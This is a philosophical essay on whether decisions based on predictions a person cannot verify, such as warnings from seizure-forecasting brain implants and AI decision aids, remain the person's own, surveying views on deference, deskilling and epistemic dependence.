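# Decisional autonomy and reliance on predictions a person cannot verify

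## The question and the terms it needs

A person has decisional autonomy when they form decisions from their own reasons and values, and nothing else controls those decisions. Almost every decision relies on some prediction, and usually the person can check at least part of it. Sometimes they cannot, as when a device warns of an event and the person has to act before anyone could see whether it is coming, with only the warning to go on. Philosophers and bioethicists disagree about whether such a decision is still the person's own. Much of their debate concerns brain implants that forecast epileptic seizures, which also provide the plainest example.

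A woman with epilepsy is about to drive to work. An implant reads the electrical activity of her brain, and a unit on her belt shows a red light, which means she is likely to have a seizure today. She feels nothing unusual. Her licence allows her to drive, and she has to leave within ten minutes or not at all. If she stays at home because of the light, is that her decision?

*An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* describes an Australian pilot study that used such a light. Fifteen patients had an implant and a belt-worn unit that glowed red for a warning, blue for safe and white for uncertain.

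### Deciding and being able to act

*Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes decisional from practical autonomy, which people ordinarily don't separate. Decisional autonomy concerns whether people decide in the light of their own desires and plans. Practical autonomy is the ability to carry out what one has decided. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, Alex has Parkinson's disease and an implanted stimulator that restores his movement. A hacker who switches the stimulator off takes away much of what Alex can do, but his decisions may remain as much his own as before. Some philosophers reply that the ability to act is a matter of liberty, not autonomy. *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, by Kiener and Douglas, instead counts both making decisions and carrying them out as part of autonomy. It matters little whether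 both are called autonomy, as long as a gain in one is not mistaken for a gain in the other.

That mistake is easy to make with the red light, because the light gives the driver more options. She can call a colleague for a lift or take a rescue medicine, and without the warning she would have had no reason to do either in time. *The Effects of Closed-Loop Brain Implants on Autonomy and Deliberation* (2018), which draws on patients from the first human trial of such implants, describes the benefit as keeping the patient in the "decisional loop". But a patient can be in the loop merely because the response requires her approval, even if she contributes nothing else to it. Both sides can therefore agree that the warning is useful and still disagree about how autonomous her decision is.

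The driver chose the implant, perhaps after long thought, but that also leaves open whether this morning's decision is hers. Pugh and colleagues distinguish autonomy over a single decision from autonomy over the course of a life, and a person can have one without the other. Ulysses, for example, ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. The plan was his own, but it worked by leaving him no say while he listened.

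### What makes a decision one's own

There is no agreed account of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) sets out several families of theory, which focus on quite different facts about the driver.

For Harry Frankfurt, a decision is autonomous when the person, on reflection, wants to be moved by the desire behind it. An addict who takes a drug while wishing that her craving did not move her fails this test. Gerald Dworkin also asks whether people endorse their motives, but he requires that their reflection be free of manipulation. Both would ask how the driver regards her own caution. If she is glad to be someone who heeds the light, staying at home is her decision. If she wishes she could ignore it but finds that she cannot, Frankfurt would say that her decision is not autonomous. His verdict does not depend on whether the light is accurate.

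Alfred Mele emphasizes control. In his view, a person must be able to assess her motives by her own reasoning and adjust them, and it matters how she came to have them. Suppose two drivers trust the light equally this morning, one because she спent months comparing its warnings with what followed, and the other because somebody tampered with her implant and produced the feeling of trust directly. Their trust may feel the same to them, but on Mele's approach only the first driver has a good claim to govern herself.

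Other philosophers tie autonomy to reasons. On their view, a self-governing person can recognise the reasons for and against what she does and change course when those reasons change. Niker, Felsen and colleagues apply this idea to evidence in *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, using an example from Blöser and colleagues. Pat, aged 70, believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. He acquired the belief honestly, and it fits everything else he thinks. His son's children were born out of wedlock and are flourishing in front of him, but he cannot reconsider. Niker and colleagues hold that this rigidity undermines his autonomy with respect to the belief. We can ask similarly whether the driver would stop heeding the light if it had been wrong ten times in a row. If nothing could shake her trust in the light, that trust would be as rigid as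 Pat's belief about marriage. However, Niker and colleagues treat what people learn from others as evidence, alongside what they perceive for themselves, so the fact that she feels no seizure coming does not by itself count against her autonomy.

Relational accounts, which owe much to Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, start from the observation that people acquire and keep the capacity to govern themselves through their dealings with others, which can strengthen or weaken their trust in their own judgement. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that a machine can be part of the network of relations that supports a person, but caution against equating its contribution with a human one. Someone who takes this approach to the driver's case would also consider the neurologist who taught her to read the light and the family who may now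 treat red as an order. Pugh and colleagues also use "relational" for a much narrower claim, that only other agents can undermine decisional autonomy. If that were true, no light could undermine the driver's decisional autonomy, though people might use one to do so. The claim would settle the driving case by itself, so there is reason to ask for an argument before accepting it.

Medical ethics mostly uses a lower standard. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress require an autonomous decision to be intentional, made with substantial understanding, and not determined by a controlling influence such as coercion, manipulation or deception. The driver acts intentionally, and a working light involves no threat or deception. It is unclear whether "a seizure is likely" gives her substantial understanding when she has no other information about the risk.

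### Four ways for an event to be out of reach

Verifying a prediction means finding out whether it is true without relying on the device that made it. The driver cannot do this before she leaves. How much she can check afterwards depends on why she could not verify the prediction beforehand.

Most obviously, the seizure has not happened yet. She could wait and see, but by then it will be too late to decide. Still, if she notes each warning and what followed, she builds up a track record of past predictions and how they turned out, which she can use to judge next month's red light.

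An event can also *happen unobserved*. A seizure may occur during sleep or leave no memory, and *Seizure Forecasting*, a paper on the views of patients and caregivers, mentions the known inaccuracies of people's own seizure reports. Her notes may then show a false alarm on a day when the warning was correct. She needs a witness or a separate recording to find the error, because waiting alone won't reveal it.

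It may also be that *the response prevents the event*. She sees red, takes her rescue medicine and has no seizure. The medicine may have stopped one, or none may have been coming, and she can't tell which. If she acts on every warning, her red days can look the same whether the device is excellent or useless. She can compare the forecast with the outcome only on blue days, when she does nothing.

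Finally, the event may be *counterfactual*, part of a course of action that the person did not take. Suppose the forecast was that she would have a seizure at the wheel if she drove, and she stays at home, so there is no drive to observe. Even a seizure in her kitchen when she would have been driving would not quite settle the question, since being on the road might have made a difference. At best, she could get evidence about other drives, hers or other people's.

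### An uncheckable event is not an opaque device

A device is opaque to its user when she cannot tell how it gets from what it measures to what it displays. Opacity is a separate problem from being unable to verify a prediction, though discussions of AI in particular tend to blend the two. Suppose the light turned red after any night when she slept less than five hours and also missed a dose, and this rule was printed on the back of the unit. She would understand the device completely but still be unable to check whether she was going to have a seizure that day. Now suppose that a program whose workings nobody can explain reports that her front tyre is flat. She can check the report by going outside and looking at the tyre.

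Kiener and Douglas describe a good test case, although they did not intend it as one. They imagine an implant, NeuroGuard, that detects an approaching seizure and stops it with an electrical pulse. Their patient, Maria, has an app that informs her of each intervention and lets her veto it. Even with this much notice, she never observes the seizures that the device prevents. An explanation of the device may give her better grounds for trusting it, but it does not let her check for herself whether a seizure was coming.

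The two problems make each other worse. In *Safeguarding Autonomy*, Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) worry about machine-learning outputs that drive decisions in place of personal choice, and they argue that a lack of transparency strengthens this effect. That seems right, since a user who can check neither the predicted event nor the reasoning behind the prediction has fewer grounds to challenge it. But even if a manufacturer made the reasoning transparent, the driver still couldn't check the event.

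### Devices that predict, advise or act

It also matters how much of the decision the device makes. Kempt and colleagues use standard decision theory, which breaks a decision into available actions, possible states of the world, probabilities for those states, and utilities, which are numbers for how much the person values each outcome. A common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

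The red light gives her a probability, but whether she should drive also depends on what she cares about. To use invented figures, suppose red means a 60 per cent chance of a seizure at some point in her sixteen waking hours, with the same risk in each hour. A half-hour drive then carries a risk of about 2 per cent. Suppose she values staying at home at 0, a seizure at the wheel at −1,000 and an ordinary day at work at 10. The expected value of driving is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, or about −10, so she should stay. If instead her father is dying across town and she values reaching him at 100, the risk is the same but the expected value of driving is about 78, so she should go.

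A predictive device gives its user only the probability of an event. An advisory device also tells the user what to do. An instruction not to drive, for example, assumes some value for the journey, which may differ from the value the driver puts on it. An automatic device carries out the response as well. This division comes from the ethicist Frederic Gilbert, and John Danaher discusses it in a 2017 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Danaher rightly adds that the line between prediction and advice is blurred. Somebody chose which events deserve a warning, and a warning implies that the user should do something about them, especially if it is shown in red. Advice can also be much more specific, such as which medicine to take and which shop sells it. It can even be enforced, as in Danaher's imagined case of a health insurer that refuses cover to patients who disregard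 it. Writers on the seizure trial call its implants "advisory", but under Gilbert's division they were predictive, because their lights showed only a level of risk.

Automatic devices raise a somewhat different question, because the patient makes no decision when they act. Pacemakers and insulin pumps already work this way. Kiener and Douglas give NeuroGuard a "Stealth Mode" that stops seizures unannounced, for a patient whom warnings would incapacitate with anxiety. Any autonomy she exercises lies in her earlier choice of that setting. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, argues that people can delegate the operational and strategic levels of action to a machine without threatening their moral autonomy. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of closed-loop medical devices…*, are warier, at least about accountability, which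 they think such devices may make harder to assign. The driver's position is more awkward than that of the patient in Stealth Mode, because she has to make a decision with very little of her own to base it on.

### Three answers

One view of the driving case is that a person who acts on a warning she cannot check has handed the decision to the device, even if she was free to ignore it. A second view is that the decision stays with her as long as her trust is well placed, because working out what to rely on is itself an exercise of judgement. A third view is that the decision is hers if she weighs the warning along with her values and whatever else she knows, but not if she sees the red warning and stops thinking.

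## The case that unchecked reliance hands the decision to the device

Frederic Gilbert makes the best-known argument for the first view in *A Threat to Autonomy?* (2015). He interviewed one patient from the first human trial of a seizure-predicting implant. The man had lived with epilepsy for more than twenty years and said the device gave him more control over his life. Gilbert does not dispute this, but suspects this kind of control is not enough for autonomy.

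In Gilbert's argument, the patient has the implant because it predicts seizures better than he can. He cannot influence its predictions, and it monitors him constantly, so he always has a new one to consult. As he comes to depend on it, he pays less attention to other signs that might have guided him just as well, and he may miss dangers that the device does not detect. He becomes passive and may start to feel powerless. Gilbert thinks it is then no longer clear where the device's advice ends and the patient's own decision begins.

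Gilbert also makes a much less persuasive argument, which questions how a patient can decide freely if the device starts the causal chain that produces the decision. A smoke alarm can start the chain that leads a family to leave their house, but nobody thinks the alarm made the decision for them. Every decision begins with something the person did not choose. If there is a problem with relying on the device, it must lie in what happens between the warning and the act.

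A single interview cannot show that unchecked reliance hands the decision to the device, especially when the patient reported feeling more in control. Gilbert says the effect of such devices on patients' feelings of autonomy is completely unknown, so his argument is about what overreliance could do. In another paper from the same year, Gilbert (2015) calls predictive and advisory devices an indispensable feature of autonomy. The two positions are compatible if the same device can support one patient's decisions and take over another's. Later interviews found some patients who ignored their implant and others who felt almost fused with it.

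### Decisional vulnerability

Suppose the driver wakes with a strange taste in her mouth that has often come before her seizures. The unit on her belt shows a blue light, which means safe. Before she had the implant, she would have stayed home because of the taste. Now she sees the blue light and decides to drive.

Writers on predictive devices use the term *decisional vulnerability* for the condition of a user who has handed deliberation to the device and follows it even against evidence at hand. They suggest that in extreme cases a user might become unable to decide anything without consulting the device, in a way that resembles addiction.

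Defenders of this view place the threat to the driver's autonomy inside her own reasoning, because nobody is interfering with her. She is free to ignore the blue light, and its manufacturer is not deceiving her. Outside influence alone does not make her decision less her own, since otherwise every predictive device would threaten autonomy, weather forecasts included. The threat arises when she stops distinguishing between what the device predicts and what she judges. She then experiences the light as her own conviction that she is safe, and she cannot resist an influence she does not notice.

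This conflicts with the claim that only other agents can undermine decisional autonomy. Someone who accepts that claim will say that the driver merely decided badly. People often ignore evidence, and a man who drives home after three glasses of wine because he feels fine makes a reckless decision that is still his own. The most plausible difference is that no evidence at hand would have changed the driver's mind. If a twitching hand would have made her put the keys down, she was careless about the taste, but if she would have driven anyway, her trust is as rigid as Pat's belief about marriage. We cannot tell which is true from a single mistake, so people should be slow to diagnose decisional vulnerability from one.

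Some bioethicists would add a condition to Beauchamp and Childress's list, that an autonomous decision must be free of *internal coercion*. Their standard examples are illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe depression. Gilbert's paper prompted the suggestion that brain implants are another example, which a neurologist who commented on it thought premature. The comparison seems strained for a light on a belt. Severe depression can damage a patient's ability to weigh any reasons, whereas the light gives its wearer one more reason to weigh. If she fails to weigh it, she has a bad habit that she may be able to change.

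Kiener and Douglas imagine a case that matches internal coercion more closely. Alex, a student with epilepsy, has an implant that stimulates his brain to create a strong, hard-to-resist urge to rest whenever more studying might bring on a seizure. Kiener and Douglas argue that the implant can still promote his autonomy overall, because it prevents seizures that he would not have avoided if it had only made suggestions. One could defend the driver's implant in the same way, since she may lose part of this morning's decision but gain many other mornings. Danaher adds in an IEET essay that the trade depends on what the device predicts. A seizure removes a person's ability to decide, so avoiding one can make up for some loss of independence beforehand. A device that warns of a violent rage may offer no such compensation, since people do not usually regard violence as a disease of autonomy.

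These are good reasons to want an implant, but they do not show that the driver's decision this morning is her own, because a trade of this kind requires her to give something up.

### A patient in mourning

Defenders of the view also give an example about grief. A woman has an implant for long-standing depression that other treatments have not relieved. Her mother dies, and the device advises her to take an antidepressant. She takes the drug because she trusts the device blindly. But sadness is probably the right response to her mother's death, and if she does not grieve now, she may be worse off later.

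The device may have measured correctly, and her brain activity might look just as it does at the start of a depressive episode. But she knows that her mother has died, and the data do not include that. Whether she should treat this sadness also depends partly on how she wants to mourn. If she takes the pill without asking whether she should, she leaves out the most important thing she knows and accepts somebody else's assumption about which feelings need medicine.

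*Closed-loop* stimulators, which adjust themselves to the brain activity they record, can have a similar effect without giving any advice. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* extends a real case to imagine a patient with such a device attending a close friend's funeral. She realises that she isn't really sad and that she has behaved inappropriately. The stimulator had detected what looked like worsening depression and counteracted it. She had no decision to hand over, since the device acted by itself. But she can at least notice that something is wrong and complain to her doctor. The woman who took the pill may notice nothing, because as far as she can tell she simply decided to take her medicine.

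Her case is a clear example of decisional vulnerability, but we can learn less from it than it seems about predictions a person cannot verify, because she knows why she is sad. Suppose the device instead predicts that her grief will turn into a depression lasting many months. She can't tell whether this is true from her mother's death or from how she feels, since the first week of grief may feel the same in either case. If she takes the drug and stays well, she won't find out whether the depression would have come. Taking the pill is now much harder to describe as surrendering her decision, since she might have thought about it for days and concluded that she could not risk losing another year. The original example is persuasive because she disregards something she knows, but in the revised one she has no such knowledge.

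### Autonomy or authenticity?

One reply to Gilbert accepts that implants can harm patients but holds that patients lose authenticity, and that a predictive implant may well increase their autonomy. Authenticity concerns the features most fundamental to a person's identity. Someone who has had epilepsy for decades may have built her habits and self-image around it. When a device starts to predict her seizures, she loses her familiar way of reading her body and surroundings. She may feel unlike herself and walk into dangers that her old caution would have kept her from. According to this reply, the loss is partial and probably temporary, because identities change throughout life and therapy after the operation can help patients adjust.

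The reply is right that Gilbert confuses autonomy with the experience of it. A patient can feel more or less autonomous than she is. The reply's account also fits patients who feel estranged from themselves after surgery, but not the driver with the strange taste in her mouth, who may feel more like herself than she has in years. The proposed remedy, adjusting to the device, could even make her worse off, since a user who has fully adjusted may be the least likely to question a blue light.

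How much the choice of word matters also depends on how one divides the concepts. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into authenticity and competence, which covers abilities such as memory, planning and self-control. On this account, a device that left someone with values that were not her own would reduce her autonomy.

### How reliance wears away skill

Buijsman and colleagues write about autonomy within a domain, such as diagnosing patients or auditing accounts. A doctor can lose some of her ability to govern herself in diagnosis while the rest of her life is unaffected. They argue that AI decision support can cause such losses, and they begin their explanation with the signs people use to notice that a tool is failing.

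A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan knows the image will be inaccurate and pauses the machine. In both cases the user stops relying on the tool and starts examining it. AI systems mostly give no such sign, and a wrong output can look exactly like a right one. Confidence scores help only a little, because small, deliberate changes to an input can make a system give a badly wrong answer with high confidence. The user therefore knows at best how often the system is right overall, and can't tell whether it is right in a particular case.

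This matters for autonomy because it affects *metacognition*, people's ability to monitor and steer their own thinking. Doubt normally prompts a person to slow down and look again. If a failing system does nothing to trigger doubt, she carries on while her decisions take her away from what she values. She has not chosen to forgo critical thinking, because she had no cue that it was needed.

NarxCare, a system that predicts whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted, shows how this can happen. It screens the patient's history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. The patient could explain this, but only if the doctor asks. As in the mourning case, the decisive fact is not in the data. Doctors also have an incentive not to ask, because those who prescribe more than the system advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences. This outside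 pressure would threaten their autonomy even if their own reasoning were sound.

The seizure implants in the Australian study had something like a failure signal, a white light that meant "uncertain". A driver who sees the white light in the morning knows that she needs to rely on something else. But she gets no such warning when the blue light wrongly indicates a low risk of seizure.

The second part of the mechanism is slower. People who rely on a system get less practice, so they become worse at the task and less sure of themselves. Both changes make them less likely to overrule the system when they should. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to work unaided, as their reliance on AI grew. They also cite findings that doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses and that auditors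 who mostly used support systems became less able to audit. In an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues, an AI tool helped students give each other better feedback. When the researchers removed the tool, the students' comments became shorter and more generic. This is evidence of dependence, but Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not track the students long term and so did not show that they had lost a skill.

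Values can shift as well. Jakesch and colleagues had people write posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased towards one side. The writers' posts leaned towards the model's view, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a person cannot judge whether a change in her values fits who she is unless she can become aware of it. They consider this loss worse than a loss of skill because it is harder to detect and repair. But the evidence for lasting change is thin. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with a biased AI system went on making its errors without it, but the researchers tested them on only one further task.

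By relying on the device, the driver could lose the habit of noticing a strange taste, a bad night or a missed dose, along with the confidence to act on it. She has no skill at reading her own brain activity to lose, because nobody can teach her that. Most of the evidence for this kind of loss comes from people doing professional or classroom tasks, so extending it to patients is a guess, though a reasonable one. Her values might change too. If she stays at home on every red day for two years, she may come to care less about the things she used to go out for, and never connect this with the light.

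Buijsman and colleagues do not regard every loss of skill as a problem. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at mental arithmetic, and a programmer who can no longer write some code unaided may still produce better code with help. Buijsman and colleagues worry more when people lose control over their values or the ability to make decisions. But calculators are far more reliable than AI systems, and their serious failures are easier to spot, so losing the skill they replace matters less.

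### The argument in general form

The case can be put as follows:

1. A decision is a person's own only if she forms it by weighing the reasons for and against it herself.
2. If a device predicts an event better than she can, and she cannot check its forecast, she has no grounds for disputing the forecast.
3. A person who has no grounds for disputing a forecast will stop deliberating and do whatever it suggests.
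4. If she does what a forecast suggests without deliberating, the device has determined her decision.
5. Therefore, when a person relies on a forecast that she cannot check, the decision is not her own.

Relational theorists will object to the first premise, because nobody deliberates alone. *Neurotechnology ethics and relational agency* (2021) compares the help people get from neural devices with the help they get from caregivers and family. Before the driver had the implant, she may have relied on her sister to tell her when she looked unwell. If she could do that and still govern herself, why should she lose her autonomy by relying on a light instead?

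The objection succeeds against any version of the premise that requires her to work everything out by herself, but it does not help a user who has stopped taking part. People would also worry if she had obeyed her sister without a thought for thirty years. As it is, she can ask her sister what looked wrong and tell her about the bad night, and either of them may change her mind. In *Autonomy in Predictive Brain Implants*, their reply to Gilbert, Widdershoven and Meynen (2015) stress the importance of dialogue. A coloured light offers none, although the driver can still talk to other people about what it shows. So the first premise should require only that she take part in the weighing, with whatever help she likes.

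The second premise is more debatable than it looks, since she might have grounds for doubting the device even if she can't check today's forecast. But the third premise is the weakest. Even if she has no grounds for disputing that a seizure is likely, she still has to decide what to do about it. She can't learn from the red light how much it matters to reach her dying father, or whether to ask a neighbour to drive her there. A person can accept a forecast completely and then deliberate for an hour. Some people won't deliberate, but that doesn't follow from their inability to check the forecast.

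People also stop deliberating about things they could easily check. Danaher compares advisory implants with Google Maps, which many people follow without question even though they can see the road. The mourning patient knew that her mother had died. Most of the professionals who lost skills were working on tasks that a competent colleague could have reviewed. In all these cases the trouble came from a habit of not checking, and the argument depends only on that habit.

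It matters whether a person can check a forecast. Someone who follows a map to a closed bridge finds out that the map was wrong and may pay more attention next time. If the driver stays at home on a red day and nothing happens, she learns very little about whether the forecast was right. Habits of unthinking reliance are probably easier to form, and harder to break, when mistakes stay hidden. But a device could prompt her to think even when she cannot check its forecast. Buijsman and colleagues recommend warning users when an input is unlike the data that a system learned from. A seizure implant could warn the driver about an unusual recording, which would give her a reason to doubt the forecast without telling her whether a seizure was coming.

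The argument is much stronger if the third premise describes a user who has stopped asking whether to trust the device and what to do about its warnings. The conclusion then covers fewer people, but they include users of maps as well as users of implants. It also becomes hard for an observer to tell whom the conclusion covers. On an ordinary red day, a driver who has thought it over and a driver who never thinks about it will both stay at home. They are likely to behave differently only when they have a strong reason to drive, such as a call from the hospital about a parent.

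## The case that well-placed trust keeps the decision with the person

A driver who has thought hard about the red light may rely on it just as completely as one who never thinks about it. Defenders of the second view care about how each driver came to trust the light. If a driver has good reason to think it predicts her seizures better than anything else she has, she governs herself by following it, much as she does when she takes a mechanic's word about her brakes.

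### How little anyone checks

The driver's position is a common one. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists some of the things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could perhaps collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and much of it takes years of training to understand. *Epistemic dependence* means believing something on a source's word without having the evidence for it.

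Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be rational. Suppose a neurologist tells the driver that missed doses make seizures more likely. The driver's only evidence is that the neurologist has done the work needed to find out, and she might not understand the research even if she read it. Hardwig argues that if this made her belief irrational, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which is absurd.

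Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years building equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then examined more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors could not have explained how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig thinks that dependence on experts undermines a person's intellectual autonomy, and that rational people accept the loss. They can choose some areas in which to think for themselves, but anyone who tried to do so everywhere would end up with crude and untested beliefs. His argument still creates a problem for the first view. If autonomy requires people to check what they rely on, hardly anyone has much of it, and the driver is no worse off than the physicists. If people can govern themselves while depending on others,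 the driver's inability to check the forecast does not show that the decision is no longer hers.

Hardwig says that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. In the case of the missed doses, it ends with the researchers. But unlike Hardwig's layperson, she is also relying on a forecast of a seizure that nobody has observed, because it hasn't happened. The chain behind the red light ends with people who know how often seizures followed red lights in the past. That is evidence that a seizure is likely, which is all the light is meant to indicate, so the chain seems to meet Hardwig's requirement. However, this evidence supports today's forecast only if her implant still works as it did then.

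### Trust with good grounds

Elizabeth Fricker, writing in 2006, denies that rational people need to live up to the supposed ideal of a person who "takes no one else's word for anything", as *Introduction: Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* quotes her. In her view, it is proper to accept what someone says if the speaker is sincere, knows enough about the matter to be almost certainly right, and is better placed to judge it than the hearer. The hearer must also recognise all this and not be aware of serious disagreement from other sources. People who trust others only under these conditions keep much of their self-government, although Fricker grants that they still run risks, such as being deceived.

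This argument depends mainly on the requirement that the hearer recognise the speaker's merits. In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker argues that hearers should assess whether a speaker is trustworthy. She opposes philosophers who think a hearer may simply assume this unless something suggests otherwise. Hearers can assess a speaker without retracing her reasoning, by asking whether she was in a position to know, whether she has a motive to lie, and whether she seems confused or evasive. A hearer who is satisfied on these points has good grounds for believing something she cannot check.

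The driver's light cannot be sincere or insincere, so Fricker's standard of sincerity applies to the people who built it and told her what red means. The light can easily be a better guide than she is, since she feels nothing before most of her seizures, but it is harder for her to recognise that it is. She has some evidence if her neurologist has explained how the warnings turned out in other patients, or if she has compared many of her own warnings with what happened to her. Without such evidence, she is gullible by Fricker's standards, even if the light is excellent.

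### Deferring as a way of governing oneself

Fricker explains how dependence can leave a person's self-government largely intact. Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher at the University of Oklahoma, goes further, claiming that a self-governing person is sometimes required to defer.

Zagzebski understands autonomy as the self's management of itself. People have faculties for perceiving, believing, desiring and feeling, and these naturally aim to fit the world, so that beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit their objects. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) defines *conscientiousness* as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. People can't step outside their own minds to compare their beliefs with the world, so they have to trust their faculties in general and watch for *dissonance*, or conflict among their mental states. For example, someone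 who remembers turning off the sprinklers but then hears them come on gives up the memory.

The driver wants to keep her job and not kill anyone on the road. To do both, she needs true beliefs about her risk, and she knows that her feelings are a poor guide to it. Ignoring the light so that she could rely on her own judgement would not be conscientious, because she would be managing herself badly by her own standards. This is why Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, says that believing on authority is compatible with autonomy and even "follows from it". Zagzebski also believes that the authority's word should replace one's own reasons on the question, but one can accept her account of autonomy without accepting that.

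Conscientiousness, in Zagzebski's account, depends on how a person uses her faculties, and she can use them well and still be wrong. The account therefore does not confuse governing oneself with being right. If the implant developed a fault overnight and the driver had no way of knowing, she would have a false belief this morning but would still have governed herself well. Someone who obeys any device that lights up, reliable or not, might be right about today's seizure despite having governed herself badly.

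Other philosophers use "autonomy" differently. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, sees a tension between autonomy and the love of truth, because a healthy intellectual life includes thinking some questions through for oneself, even though that is usually not the best way to find the answer. In this sense, the driver gives up a little autonomy whenever she defers, but the loss seems small in her case. There is some value in working out for oneself whether a war is just, but hardly any in working out whether one is about to have a seizure.

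A more serious difficulty is that Zagzebski's test depends on dissonance. She says that the only test of whether a belief fits the world is whether it survives conscientious reflection, now and in the future. She describes believing something as a bet that later experience will not count against it. Her example of a lost bet is a father who cannot accept that his son has died in a war. New evidence keeps conflicting with his belief, and he has to keep inventing reasons why each source is mistaken. The driver who stays at home on a red day will probably never find out if the forecast was wrong, so her trust would survive reflection just as easily if the light were useless. Zagzebski's test can therefore help her only if something could conflict with her trust, such as a seizure on a blue day or a neurologist's doubts about the device.

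### Authority as a service

Zagzebski adapts her conditions for authority from the legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz. On Raz's *service conception*, an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Under his *normal justification thesis*, roughly, a party has authority over a person if she would act better on her own reasons by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. In Zagzebski's version for belief, the condition is that the person is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out alone. She allows that a GPS system can be an authority in this sense, so there is no obvious reason to exclude a seizure implant.

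Suppose the driver will have seizures on 20 out of 100 days. The light is red on 20 mornings, and she has a seizure on 12 of those days. If she stays at home whenever it is red, she goes out on 80 days and has a seizure on 8 of them. If she instead stays at home on the 20 mornings when she feels worst, and her feelings have nothing to do with her seizures, she still goes out on 80 days but can expect a seizure on about 16 of them. These figures are invented, but they show that the thesis is comparative. The light gives 8 false alarms and misses 8 seizures, but following it still serves her own aims better than following her feelings. She doesn't need to know which warnings were false, although she does need some reason to believe that the light's overall figures are good.

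Under the thesis, a predictive device has authority only over the forecast, because a red light contains no directive. An advisory device does issue directives, but they have authority only when they are based on a value for the journey that is close to the driver's own. On the day her father is dying, the driver would follow her own reasons better by using the forecast and ignoring the advice.

Raz adds a second condition, that authority is justified only on matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would think that the driver should choose her own husband, even if a matchmaker could choose a better one. Raz's condition therefore protects some decisions even from an authority that knows best.

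Commuting with epilepsy is not a good candidate for this protection, because other people on the road have no reason to care whether the commuter reached a dangerous decision by herself. But Raz's condition helps to explain what went wrong for the woman who took an antidepressant because her device advised it after her mother died. How to mourn a parent is plausibly something people should decide for themselves. If so, she should not have let the device decide, even if its advice would have left her happier. She could still consult it for a forecast, because Raz's condition concerns who makes the decision and leaves her free to get facts from the best source.

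The division is less clear in practice. Once the driver accepts that a seizure is likely, her values may leave only one sensible option, and the forecast then determines what she does almost as firmly as an order would. Defenders of the second view can reply that the forecast has this effect only because of her values, as the case of her dying father shows.

### Implants that widen a person's control

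Research on predictive brain implants offers some support for this view. In *Are Predictive Brain Implants an indispensable feature of autonomy?*, Gilbert and Cook (2015) begin with the worry that patients may feel a loss of control after surgery, and ask what would be morally wrong with the device being in control. They then report findings from patients who had the new implants, and conclude that predictive and advisory devices are an indispensable feature of autonomy rather than a threat to it.

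For someone whose seizures come without warning, every decision to drive, swim or bathe a baby is partly a gamble, and a good forecast lets her values affect the outcome. This claim is more plausible than the claim that the forecast is "indispensable" to her autonomy. Many people with epilepsy ran their own lives before seizure predictors existed, and the driver would not lose all her autonomy if her battery failed. Patients' accounts of their experience can support the weaker claim, but they can't establish it.

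Kiener and Douglas's imagined implant, NeuroGuard, stops seizures with electrical pulses. Their patient Maria used to have a seizure every week, and her fear distorted her view of her own situation. With the implant, she has one or two seizures a year. Kiener and Douglas say her autonomy has grown in two respects. She has more control over what she can safely do, and because she is less anxious, she judges her circumstances more accurately.

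Only the second of these clearly concerns decisional autonomy. The first is mostly a gain in practical autonomy, and it comes from the pulses. If NeuroGuard only issued forecasts, Maria would still have a seizure every week, though she might have time to get to the sofa first. Maria's calmer judgement is more relevant to the driver, who might also think more clearly if she did not have to treat every morning as dangerous.

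Kiener and Douglas do not think such implants are always good for autonomy. In one of their cases, Daniel controls his own NeuroGuard and finds a setting that makes him deeply tranquil. He keeps turning it up until the pursuit of calm dominates his life. In another, Robert, who has bipolar disorder, has a different imaginary implant, EmoTune, which evens out extreme emotions. He is offered a stressful job far from his family and therapist, and whenever he starts to feel anxious about it, EmoTune calms him. He accepts the job and his health suffers. His anxiety was one of his ways of recognizing that the move was a bad idea. However, they think EmoTune may increase autonomy in the long run for Taylor, a trauma patient who uses it for a while so that he can take part in therapy.

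Kiener and Douglas discuss the case of Victor, a pianist whose EmoTune implant controls his bipolar disorder but dulls his passion for music. The implant then begins to affect the dexterity of his hands. He could switch to another treatment, but he no longer cares about playing, so he consents to keep using it. He understands the facts and nobody is pressuring him. Kiener and Douglas still think it would be reckless for his doctors to simply accept his consent, because the implant may have caused his indifference. They suggest pausing or weakening the implant while he decides, or asking him before treatment how doctors should handle his later consent.

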